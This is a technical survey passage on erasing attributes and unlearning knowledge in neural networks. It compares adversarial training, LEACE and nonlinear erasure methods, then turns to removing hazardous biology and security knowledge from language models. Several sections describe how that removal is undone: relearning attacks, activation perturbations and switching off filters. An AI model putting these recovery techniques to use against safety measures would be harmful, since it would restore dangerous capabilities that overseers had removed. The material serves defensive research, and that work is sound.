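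When the task was sentiment and the attribute was race, the discriminator's accuracy fell to 49.0%, which suggests that training had removed the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its features. The attacker had the same architecture as the discriminator and used the same data, but it was right 56.0% of the time. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it was right 59.7% of the time. With 10,000 tweets in the first test, chance would rarely move the result by more than one percentage point.

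| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy without a discriminator | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some information about race but very little about gender or age. The discriminator's accuracy was about 50% in all four cases, so it did not reflect these differences.

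Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because attackers trained on nine-tenths of the training tweets and tested on the rest were right 58% to 64% of the time. They should have been at chance if the extractor had hidden the attribute only in the training tweets. Rare words may be part of the explanation. Tweets that almost every attacker classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers disagreed, and the network may have seen those words too few times to change how it treated them.

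### Why a defeated discriminator proves little

The extractor learns to defeat the current discriminator, and it can do this without removing the attribute. Suppose one feature is +1 for women and −1 for men, and the discriminator predicts "woman" whenever the feature is positive. If the extractor swaps the signs, every prediction is wrong. The discriminator then adapts, and the extractor swaps the signs back. Over many rounds the discriminator is right about half the time, but at any point a new classifier could learn the current signs and be right every time.

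*Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal* (Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete, 2021) reports a test of gradient reversal on brain scans from two scanners, in which the discriminator's final accuracy was 7.2%. Reversing its answers would identify the scanner correctly 92.8% of the time, so the features still contained information about the scanner.

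They therefore replaced gradient reversal with a confusion loss. For two scanners, if g is the discriminator's probability for the first one, the extractor minimises

−½ log g − ½ log(1 − g).

The confusion loss is lowest at g = ½, so training doesn't push the extractor to make the discriminator confidently wrong. It also avoids the vanishing gradient described earlier. If g = sigmoid(t), where t is the discriminator's raw score, the slope of the confusion loss with respect to t is g − ½. For an image from the first scanner, the slope under gradient reversal has size 1 − g. When the discriminator is 99.9% sure of the correct answer, the slope is 0.499 for the confusion loss and 0.001 in size for gradient reversal.

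Even with the confusion loss, the extractor can leave the attribute recoverable. If it shrinks the feature that reveals the attribute from ±1 to ±0.01, the current discriminator's output will be close to ½, but a new classifier with larger weights can still separate the groups perfectly.

### Brain scanners

Dinsdale and colleagues trained their main network to predict age from scans in three collections: UK Biobank, OASIS and Whitehall II. Before any unlearning, they trained the discriminator until it could identify the scanner. They then made three updates per batch. The first improved the age prediction, the second improved the discriminator with the extractor frozen, and the third lowered the confusion loss with the discriminator frozen.

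The next table gives the average error in years. UK Biobank supplied over 80% of the training scans, so Dinsdale and colleagues also tried giving each collection equal weight without unlearning.

| Training | UK Biobank | OASIS | Whitehall II | Scanner identified (chance is 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.24 | 4.19 | 2.89 | 96% |
| Equal weight for each collection | 3.55 | 3.90 | 2.62 | 98% |
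| Equal weight and unlearning | 3.38 | 3.90 | 2.56 | 34% |

Unlearning the scanner didn't make the age predictions worse. Most of the improvement on the two smaller collections came from the equal weights, but unlearning helped more on scans from a new scanner. When the network was trained on only OASIS and Whitehall II, its error on UK Biobank scans was 4.56 years without unlearning and 3.38 years with it.

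The 34% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Dinsdale and colleagues obtained it by freezing the features and continuing to train the discriminator until it stopped improving. This is a better test than the discriminator's accuracy during adversarial training, but the discriminator still starts from the weights that the extractor was just trained to fool. A classifier that starts from random weights might do better.

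The experiment was repeated on a network that labels the tissue in each part of a scan, this time with a separate classifier to identify the scanner. When the discriminator had been attached to the last layer before the output, the classifier was right 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the discriminator had been attached to the narrowest layer, in the middle of the network, the classifier was right 100% of the time. This kind of network has connections that bypass the middle layer, so the later layers could still get the scanner information from earlier ones.

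### Gender in recommender systems

A recommender system can encode a user's gender without being given it, because viewing and listening habits differ by gender. Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, added a discriminator with gradient reversal to a system that compresses each user's history into a short vector and predicts further items from it. They then trained a new attacker to predict gender from the frozen vectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on men and women, so guessing scores 0.5. NDCG measures the quality of the top ten recommendations and is higher when relevant items are near the top.

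| Data | Attacker's balanced accuracy before | After | NDCG before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (6,040 users) | 0.707 | 0.572 | 0.621 | 0.593 |
| Music (19,972 users) | 0.717 | 0.609 | 0.211 | 0.206 |

The attacker lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing on films and half of it on music. Strengthening the gradient reversal brought the discriminator close to chance on films, but the new attackers consistently did better than the discriminators.

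Removing gender may explain little of the loss of quality. Ganhör and colleagues chose the ordinary system at its best epoch and the adversarial one at the epoch where the discriminator did worst. That epoch was usually near the end of training, when both systems had begun to overfit. The adversarial system was no worse than the ordinary system was at its last epoch. A follow-up paper, *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024), extends the approach to several attributes at once.

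### Stronger and more numerous opponents

If one discriminator misses part of the attribute, a larger one or several together might detect more of it. Elazar and Goldberg tried both, and also gave the discriminator's loss more weight. The table shows the accuracy of a new attacker. The main task was sentiment for race, and mentions for gender and age.

| Discriminator during training | Race | Gender | Age |
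|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| One with 300 hidden units | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| One with 8,000 hidden units | 57.1% | 55.4% | 59.8% |
| One with 300 units and 1.5 times the weight | 57.4% | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| Five with 300 units each | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

Five discriminators worked best among these settings, perhaps because the extractor can't evade five different classifiers with one change. But the attacker still beat chance, and adding more discriminators made training unstable. With ten, the network never learned its main task. Training with the largest single discriminator left slightly more information about age than training with none. Elazar and Goldberg also tried resetting the discriminator to random weights every few epochs, which should keep the extractor from adapting to any one discriminator for long, but this worked no better than the other methods.

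Training a new attacker from scratch is more useful as a test than as a remedy. If the attacker can predict the attribute, the features still contain it, but if it fails, a different attacker might still succeed. A reasonable test would therefore train several kinds of attacker to convergence on frozen features and report the highest accuracy any of them reaches on new data.

### Linear erasure by formula

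*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for removing an attribute so that linear classifiers cannot recover it, which avoids the search for a strong enough opponent. The earlier method R-LACE (2022) uses a game. According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), a linear predictor is trained to recover the attribute while a linear transformation of limited rank is optimized to prevent this.

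Their central theorem is that linear classifiers can learn nothing about an attribute exactly when every group has the same average feature vector. The proof that equal averages are sufficient is short. The loss is convex in the classifier's score, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. A linear classifier's average score is its score at the average feature vector. If that vector is the same for every group, the classifier can't achieve a lower average loss than one that gives every input the same score.

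LEACE is the smallest linear edit that makes the averages equal. Suppose the attribute has two values. Let μ be the overall mean of the features, d the difference between the two group means, and Σ the covariance matrix of the features, and assume that Σ is invertible. The formula then simplifies to

r(z) = z − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d].

The fraction measures how far the feature vector z lies along the direction that best separates the groups, and the edit moves z back by that amount. Replacing z − μ with d, the difference between the group means, makes the fraction equal to 1, so the edit subtracts d from itself and leaves no difference between the means.

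Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT, an early language model, using short biographies labelled with gender and profession. Linear classifiers could no longer predict gender, while accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. R-LACE came close to the same result but took about a hundred times as long. Like Representation Unlearning, LEACE changes only the features, so someone who has the original extractor can still read the unedited ones.

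The guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to compute the means. It also concerns only classifiers trained with a convex loss, so it doesn't rule out every possible threshold. Suppose half of group A has a feature of −1 and the other half +1, while everyone in group B has 0. Both means are 0, so a linear classifier trained with the usual loss gives the same answer for everyone. But if the groups are equally large, guessing "A" whenever the feature exceeds 0.5 is right 75% of the time.

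The third limit matters most. A nonlinear classifier can check whether the feature is zero and separate the groups perfectly. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found the same weakness in four large image models. They erased attributes such as smiling from the features of celebrity photographs, then measured the AUC of attackers trying to detect the erased attributes, averaged over 85 attribute-task pairs.

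| Attacker | AUC after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 exactly |
| Linear, tested on new data | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, tested on new data | 0.863–0.903 |

The first result is true by construction, so it says nothing about how well the attribute is hidden from other attackers.

### When the attribute predicts the label

Removing an attribute lowers accuracy if the attribute is correlated with the label the network is supposed to predict. Suppose men wrote 80 of 100 happy tweets and 20 of 100 sad ones, and women wrote the rest. If a network classifies all 200 tweets correctly, anyone who sees its predictions can guess "man" for every happy tweet and "woman" for every sad one, and be right 80% of the time.

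If the predictions must be independent of gender, the network has to label the same number n of tweets happy for each gender. It then makes at least 80 − n mistakes on the men's tweets and at least n − 20 on the women's. That is at least 60 mistakes in 200 tweets, so accuracy can't exceed 70%. This bound depends only on the correlation between gender and happiness and applies to every method.

| Share of happy tweets by men (and of sad tweets by women) | Highest possible accuracy with independent predictions |
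|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 90% |
| 70% | 80% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 90% | 60% |

Equal averages are a weaker requirement, but they have an odd side effect. Give every happy tweet a score of 1 and every sad tweet a score of 0. The average is 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women. Subtracting 0.6 from all the men's scores makes the averages equal:

| | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Women | 1 | 0 |

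Before this change, someone who already knew a tweet was happy would learn nothing more about its author's gender from the score. Now a happy tweet with a score of 0.4 must be by a man. The difference between a man's happy tweet and a woman's sad one has also shrunk from 1 to 0.4, so a little noise in the scores will cause more mistakes.

He and colleagues prove that linear methods can't avoid this conflict. If a score has the same average for men and women within each label, its overall averages for the two groups differ by β times the difference between its averages for the two labels, where β is the difference in how often the two groups have the first label (0.6 here). So when β isn't zero, the overall averages can be equal only if the score has the same average for both labels or if its average differs between men and women with the same label.

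In their medical example, the task is to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube but only 11% of those without. He and colleagues compared LEACE with a variant that removes the differences between group means separately within each diagnosis.

| Measure (AUC) | Original features | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
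|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The variant preserved much more of the linear classifier's accuracy and hid the tube about equally well, though neither version hid it completely. A test that ignored the diagnosis would have missed the remaining information about the tube. An attacker who used only the LEACE features reached an AUC of 0.804, below the 0.886 from knowing the diagnosis alone, so the features would seem to reveal nothing beyond what the diagnosis does.

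Adversarial training can handle a correlation between the unwanted attribute and the main task by restricting the discriminator's data. Dinsdale and colleagues built a training set in which 80% of the younger people were female and 80% of the older people were male, then tried to remove sex from a network that predicts age. When the discriminator used all the scans, training became unstable after about five epochs. The average error on UK Biobank rose from 3.45 to 5.25 years, and a classifier could still identify sex 65% of the time. They then trained the discriminator and the confusion loss only on a subset in which sex and age were unrelated, while the age loss still used every scan. The error was 3.53 years, and the classifier identified sex 54% of the time. Age does not help predict sex in such a subset, so removing sex does not push the extractor to remove information about age. No such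 subset would have existed if all the older people had been men.

### Nonlinear erasure without a discriminator

Recent methods try to remove nonlinear information by minimising a direct measure of dependence. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. For n examples, they estimate it as

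HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH).

K is a table of how similar the features of each pair of examples are, L is the same for their attributes, and H subtracts the averages. The result is large when examples with similar features tend to have similar attributes. For suitable measures of similarity, the true value is zero only if the features and the attribute are independent. The Obliviator method trains a series of small networks that gradually transform the features, lowering this value while keeping the transformed features dependent on the task label and the original features.

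They tested Obliviator on tweets and biographies, trying several nonlinear attackers each time and reporting the most accurate. They compared it with earlier methods, including one based on adversarial training. On features from a BERT model trained for each task, the best earlier methods left the attacker's accuracy 12 to 14 points above that of always guessing the larger group. Obliviator brought the attacker close to that baseline and kept more task accuracy at every level of erasure. This is much stronger evidence of erasure than a defeated discriminator, although the estimate comes from a finite sample and another attacker might still succeed.

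How much accuracy is lost on other tasks depends on how the model arranges its features. With features from the language model DeepSeek, Obliviator removed gender from the biographies with only a mild loss of accuracy on profession. The loss was larger with BERT's features. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off partly reflects the model and not only a real connection between gender and profession. The trade-off grew worse when they skewed the data so that race predicted sentiment. They attribute this to biased estimates of dependence, but the counting argument above implies some loss on such data even with perfect estimates.

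Other methods face the same trade-off. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reduces the number of dimensions, then matches the feature densities of the groups. Keeping fewer dimensions removes more of the attribute, but beyond a certain point it mainly harms performance on the task. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gradually increased the dependence between the attribute and one useful component of the data. The attribute stayed hidden throughout and the independent components survived almost intact, but the dependent component became steadily harder to recover.

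Belrose and colleagues doubt that any general method can protect against all nonlinear attackers without damaging the features, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. They note that in the worst case, the features could contain the attribute in encrypted form. No practical attacker could find it there, and an erasure method probably couldn't either.

### Image domains in CLIP

In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied SURE's approach to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They wanted to know how well CLIP handles kinds of image that weren't in its training data. Such images are hard to find because the training data came from so much of the web, so they tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles.

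They also had no natural held-out set, because there were no unseen images, so they used random noise. Their discriminator learned to tell DomainNet images from noise, and gradient reversal trained the image encoder to make the two indistinguishable. To preserve CLIP's other abilities, they also trained it on 595,000 ordinary images with captions. The table gives its accuracy in percent. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of the objects in ImageNet.

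| Images | Original CLIP | Training on captioned images only | With unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet | 54.2 | 52.0 | 48.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| Average of 33 other datasets | 51.1 | 49.7 | 45.5 |

Son and colleagues take the larger drop on DomainNet as confirmation that unlearning worked. But a discriminator can separate any real picture from noise by looking for edges, smooth areas or recognisable objects, without having to learn what distinguishes a sketch from a photograph. Defeating the discriminator therefore means removing whatever makes DomainNet images look like pictures, including the content that CLIP needs to classify them.

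The results fit this explanation. Unlearning lowered accuracy by 11.7 points on DomainNet's sketches but by only 0.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, so CLIP seems to have lost something specific to DomainNet rather than its general ability to recognise sketches. Accuracy also fell on DomainNet's photographs, a style that was presumably common in the captioned images. Because noise is so easy to identify, the discriminator could also quickly become too accurate to provide a useful gradient.

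Son and colleagues acknowledge that they used noise as a substitute for unseen data. To remove a style, it would be better to compare sketches and photographs of the same objects, so that style is the only consistent difference. A new classifier could then test whether the features still contain information about the style, which a drop in accuracy can't show.

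## Removing knowledge from language models

People who want to remove knowledge from a language model usually name a subject, such as dangerous virology or the life of one author, and the forget set is only a sample of the relevant texts. The rest are hard to find because the same knowledge can appear in a sentence or two of a document about something else. For example, Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned some French from stray phrases in its English training documents. Retraining a large model is rarely affordable, so researchers mostly judge unlearning by what the model can still answer.

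The most common test is WMDP, a set of four-choice questions on biology and computer security that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The scores are only a rough measure of that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for guessing. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that models with the same multiple-choice score can behave quite differently when they have to write an answer.

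A low score on the test questions doesn't show that the knowledge has left the weights. To check, researchers try relearning, which means training the model briefly on related text and asking the questions again. In the more careful experiments, that text doesn't contain the answers, so if the model then gives them, they must still have been stored in its weights.

### An opponent that changes the activations

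Latent adversarial training uses an adversary that alters the network's features, whereas SURE's adversary, a discriminator, only reads them. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied latent adversarial training to several problems, including unlearning, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*.

Split the model at a hidden layer, and let h be the activations that the earlier layers compute from a forget text. The later layers turn h into a probability p(y | h) for the next token y. The opponent looks for a small change δ to the activations that brings the removed knowledge back, meaning one that makes p(y | h + δ) as high as possible. Training then changes the model's weights θ so that the probability stays low despite δ. For a single token, one can write both steps as

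min over θ of { L_retain(θ) + average over forget texts of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log(1 − p(y | h + δ)) ] }.

Here L_retain is the usual loss on the retain set and ε limits the size of the change. (The paper prints the logarithm without its minus sign.) The program finds δ by taking several gradient steps, shortening δ whenever its length exceeds ε. It then holds δ fixed and updates the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by altering several layers at once.

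A small example shows how this differs from a discriminator. Suppose the model gives the forbidden answer with probability sigmoid(w·h + b), where w·h = 2, b = −6 and w has length 3. The probability is 1.8%. The best δ of length 1 points along w and adds 3 to the score, which raises the probability to 27%. Training can prevent this by changing h, but it can also shrink w to a tenth of its length. The attacked probability is then only 0.4%, but h is unchanged, so a discriminator or a new classifier on h would work as well as before.

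A large enough δ can also cause the opposite error, by supplying an answer that the model never knew. When O'Brien and colleagues optimised changes to the activations of models trained without texts on the subject, the models' multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but their scores on a version without listed options did not. The researchers suspect that the changes brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Training against such changes may therefore penalise a model for knowledge it doesn't have, so the choice of ε matters a great deal.

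Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters that originally answered 62.5% of the biology questions correctly. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget texts, lowered this to 37.4% on its own and to 26.9% with adversarial training. After relearning on a tiny sample of the forget texts, accuracy rose to 63.0% without adversarial training and 55.4% with it. Across all their experiments on WMDP, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model without adversarial training and 59.9% with it.

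Part of that improvement comes from the lower starting point. On the biology questions, relearning raised the score of the model trained with the opponent by 28.5 points and that of the model trained without it by 25.6. The opponent evidently removed more of the knowledge the model showed before relearning, but on these questions it didn't make that knowledge harder to recover.

In *AGTAO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the same adversarial training more stable. They use the adversary only when the gradient of the unlearning loss is small, and add a penalty when the forget and retain gradients point in conflicting directions. On the computer security questions, their method reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 44.0% to 25.3%, compared with 26.4% for latent adversarial training, and it preserved general knowledge better. On TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of invented authors, their combined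 measure of remaining memorisation fell to 0.01, while a retrained model scored 0.29. Judged against the retrained model, the method removes too much, although they treat lower scores as better.

Relearning changes a model's weights, so *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) trains against small changes to the weights, using a technique called sharpness-aware minimisation. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model to defeat small decoders at several layers, which learn to write out the removed answers from the activations. After relearning on news articles, this model reproduced 61% less of the removed text than a model trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, and its score for factual knowledge of the articles was 19% lower. These results support the idea that removing information from the activations themselves helps,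 although the smaller drop in factual knowledge suggests that facts are harder to remove than wording.

### Pushing activations towards a random vector

The best-known method without an opponent is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which appeared in 2024. It draws a random vector u once and trains a few layers to lower

average over forget tokens of ‖h − cu‖² + α × (average over retain tokens of ‖h − h₀‖²),

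where h₀ is the original model's activation for the same token. The constant c sets how far the forget activations have to move, and α sets how strictly the retain activations must stay in place. The later layers then receive a meaningless vector whenever a text concerns the removed subject.

RMU is quick and fairly precise. In *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran it for 150 steps on Zephyr-7B. Accuracy fell from 64.7% to 28.8% on biology and from 44.8% to 28.0% on computer security. Accuracy on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 56.9%.

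Ordinary training would not send the activations for every text on a subject to the same random point, cu. Someone with the weights could recognise the forbidden subject by measuring how close the activations are to cu, so a discriminator would easily separate forget texts from other texts. The method makes the model's answers on the subject useless, but it doesn't make the activations resemble a retrained model's.

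Chen and colleagues also point out that RMU pushes on all features alike, including those that harmless texts need. Their variant, SRMU, first compares each feature's average activation on forget texts, v_f, with its average on retain texts, v_r. In one version the feature's importance is

I = log(1 + v_f / v_r),

rescaled so that the largest value is 1. The target for each feature is then c times its importance, with a random sign. A feature that is three times as active on forget texts has an importance of log 4 before rescaling, and one that is equally active on both has log 2. The shared feature's target is therefore still half as large. Features of low importance aren't left alone either, because their target is close to zero instead of their original value.

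SRMU made small gains on the standard test, scoring 28.5% on biology and 25.8% on computer security, with 57.1% on MMLU. Chen and colleagues report a larger advantage when the retain texts come from the same field as the forget texts and share 20 to 30% of their vocabulary, where the older methods collapsed.

These figures describe models before any further training. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B, then retrained the model on one part of the forget set and tested it on questions from another part. Unlearning lowered accuracy on computer security from 57.6% to 28.7%, and retraining raised it to 54.6%, restoring 90% of the lost accuracy. On biology, retraining restored 62%.

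### Why the knowledge comes back

Relearning one part of a subject can restore the rest if unlearning has left the knowledge in place and added a single mechanism that suppresses it, because any training that disables this mechanism for one part also disables it for the rest. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) call such a mechanism an inhibitor in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*.

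A test of this idea used a toy classifier of points in a plane, which had to forget two groups, A and B. After ordinary unlearning, relearning B alone raised accuracy on A from 2% to 93%. In a staged version, the classifier first forgot A while keeping B, which required an inhibitor specific to A, and only then forgot both. Relearning B then raised accuracy on A to just 30%.

When the same procedure used RMU on Zephyr-7B, relearning the parts that the model had forgotten last restored little of what it had forgotten first, but relearning the first parts still restored the later ones. Forgetting in stages therefore helps most when an attacker happens to have only the parts forgotten last. Relearning on ordinary prose recovered more than relearning on multiple-choice questions.

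A more detailed explanation concerns where unlearning changes the activations. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and principal component analysis ranks these directions by how much of the variation each accounts for. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on texts about hazardous biology. The leading directions corresponded to very common words and broad terms such as "virus", while the minor ones responded to specialised facts. The top 50 directions also accounted for 36% of the variation on harmless texts from the same field.

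Existing methods mostly alter the shared directions. Sondej and colleagues analysed part of the weight change and found that 33 to 41% of that part was in those top 50 directions for older unlearning methods, and 34% for relearning. Because relearning alters the same directions, it easily reverses unlearning. Altering shared directions would also explain why unlearning so often damages harmless abilities.

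Xiao and colleagues reached the same diagnosis and derived a formula for it. If σ² is the variance of the activations in some direction, the share of the unlearning that relearning reverses in that direction after T steps is about

1 − exp(−kσ²T),

with k a constant. Take two directions, one with 100 times the variance of the other. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change in the first, it has reversed only 2.3% in the second. The derivation treats the network as approximately linear and assumes that the relearning texts have the same leading directions as the forget texts, but the measurements fit it. Recovery often exceeded 90% in the leading directions and was much lower in the minor ones.

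### Leaving the shared directions alone

RepSelect acts on this diagnosis by filtering the weight update. It begins by training a small temporary add-on to the model on the forget texts, so that any suppressed behaviour shows itself. This plays a similar part to the opponent in latent adversarial training. The program then adds up the gradients over the forget set, finds their leading directions v_i with sizes λ_i, and shrinks each vector a that makes up the update:

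a′ = a − Σ_i (1 − λ_min/λ_i) ⟨a, v_i⟩ v_i.

Here λ_min is the smallest size. A direction 20 times that size keeps 5% of its share of the gradient. The program updates the weights once with the filtered gradient and discards the add-on.

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five older methods, including RMU, on three models and five forget sets. After relearning, they measured how far the probability of the removed answers was still below the original model's. RepSelect's reduction was 4 to 40 times that of the best older method, with a median of 10. An earlier abstract of *RepSelect*, listed at ICML 2026, gave a range of 4 to 50 for fewer forget sets. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average token probability in the biology answers rose from 1.7% after unlearning to 3.3% after relearning.

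The ratios are large partly because the older methods achieved so little in this comparison. Every method had to stop once the model's predictions on ordinary text had changed by a small fixed amount. Within that limit, RMU hardly reduced the biology knowledge. It removed more in the other experiments, which allowed it to do more damage.

RepSelect also did much better with facts than with behaviour. For texts encouraging cruelty to animals, the probability per token after relearning was only about 13% below the original model's. Sondej and colleagues argue that this reduction compounds, making a particular 50-token answer about a thousand times less likely (0.87⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001). But that calculation applies to one exact wording, and a model can express the same sentiment in many ways.

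Xiao and colleagues change the loss instead of the update. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the leading directions from h before computing a loss such as RMU's, so the loss can fall only through changes in the minor directions. They combined it with MLP breaking, which makes a layer's output perpendicular to its original output, and with CIR, an earlier gradient filter that works much like RepSelect's. Each cell gives accuracy in percent after unlearning, then after relearning. The last set of questions is about the years of historical events.

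| Method | Computer security | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7, then 54.6 | 26.7, then 49.8 | 33.0, then 64.3 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8, then 53.9 | 28.0, then 48.7 | 30.8, then 54.9 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3, then 55.8 | 29.9, then 58.8 | 27.0, then 51.5 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2, then 37.2 | 22.1, then 29.7 | 32.7, then 39.4 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9, then 31.6 | 22.8, then 26.4 | 25.9, then 30.9 |

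The last row is impressive because the model's accuracy on biology after relearning is near the 25% that guessing would give. But most of the improvement comes from CIR. On computer security, CIR lowered the accuracy after relearning by 18.6 points, and MCU lowered it by another 5.6. Without CIR, MCU made little difference except on the years.

A control experiment supports the explanation. When Xiao and colleagues removed 32 random directions instead of the leading ones, accuracy on computer security after relearning was 37.6%, about the same as without MCU, so the benefit depends on which directions the method avoids. CIR also greatly reduced the side effects, as the diagnosis predicts. In the computer security experiment, RMU alone lowered the MMLU score from 65.1% to 52.8%, but with CIR the score fell only to 64.1%.

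### Finding the features of one author

The same imbalance causes trouble for methods that first try to locate the knowledge. One such method is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, and then look for directions that are active only on the forget texts. But the autoencoder is trained to reproduce the activations as closely as possible, which mainly rewards capturing what varies most.

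Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, used TOFU's invented authors to compare background directions with those specific to the forget texts. They took the three leading directions of the activations on background texts, removed them from the activations on the forget texts, and found the three leading directions of what remained. The background directions had about 329 times as much energy (average squared length) as the remaining ones. Giving one author a separate direction would therefore do little to reduce an ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error.

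Their method, SCALPEL, adds a contrastive loss. They rewrite the questions about each author in several ways while keeping the facts unchanged. Training pulls the autoencoder's outputs for the same author together and pushes them away from its outputs for retained and general texts. The program then selects the features that are much more active on a forgotten author than on the background, and subtracts them from the activations whenever they appear:

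h̃ = h − s Σ_q z_q d_q,

where z_q is the activity of feature q, d_q is its direction and s is the strength of the filter.

Zehavi and colleagues describe their results on three families of models as competitive with RMU and much better than those of ordinary autoencoders. One can also inspect which features the filter removes. But the filter runs while the model is in use and leaves the weights unchanged, and Zehavi and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Anyone who has the weights can therefore restore the knowledge by switching the filter off, without any relearning.

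### Models that never learned the subject

A retrained model is easy to obtain for TOFU, because the benchmark tests knowledge about invented authors, which the model learns in a short final round of training. One only has to repeat that round without some of the authors, as *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) does for models of up to eight billion parameters. But Sondej and colleagues avoid such benchmarks because knowledge added at the end may be easier to remove permanently than knowledge from the main training.

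For knowledge learned in the main training, the closest thing to a retrained model comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without texts related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. This only approximates leaving out the unwanted knowledge. They chose to remove many harmless documents rather than miss harmful ones, and some relevant passages may still have got through.

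They compared the filtered models with an unfiltered model treated by circuit breaking, with and without latent adversarial training. Circuit breaking makes a model's activations on harmful texts perpendicular to what they were before. Before any further training, the two approaches looked about equally good. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, while filtering did slightly better when the model had to judge each answer separately. Both left general abilities almost unchanged.

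The filtered models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as the treated models could. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats, yet it quickly made circuit breaking stop working. Since the articles didn't teach the subject, the knowledge that returned must have been in the treated models all along.

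Filtered models could still answer questions well when given a passage containing the answer, while models with circuit breaking could not. Any retrained model that can use a passage would do the same as the filtered models, so this isn't a failure of unlearning, but people who want to prevent misuse may want more than unlearning. Combining filtering with circuit breaking helped against several attacks, but no combination withstood an attack that both trained the model further on the subject and gave it a passage containing the answer.

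Rathi and Radford filtered medical content out of training data, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and found that removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. With document filtering, the factor was about 30.

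Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine in *DETER*, and measured how much medical text a filtered model needs before it predicts it as well as an unfiltered model does. They also tried applying RMU after filtering, and tried suppressing the subject throughout training by raising the loss on some of the removed documents every 50 steps. The table gives the results for models with about a billion parameters.

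| Training | Tokens of medical text needed | Compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.47 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | 2.16 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20.36 |

Even the filtered model caught up after training on very little text. This may not contradict O'Brien and colleagues' findings, though it seems to, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicts medical articles. A model can improve at that by learning the articles' style and vocabulary before it learns many of the facts. Medicine also overlaps heavily with the biology that stayed in the training data.

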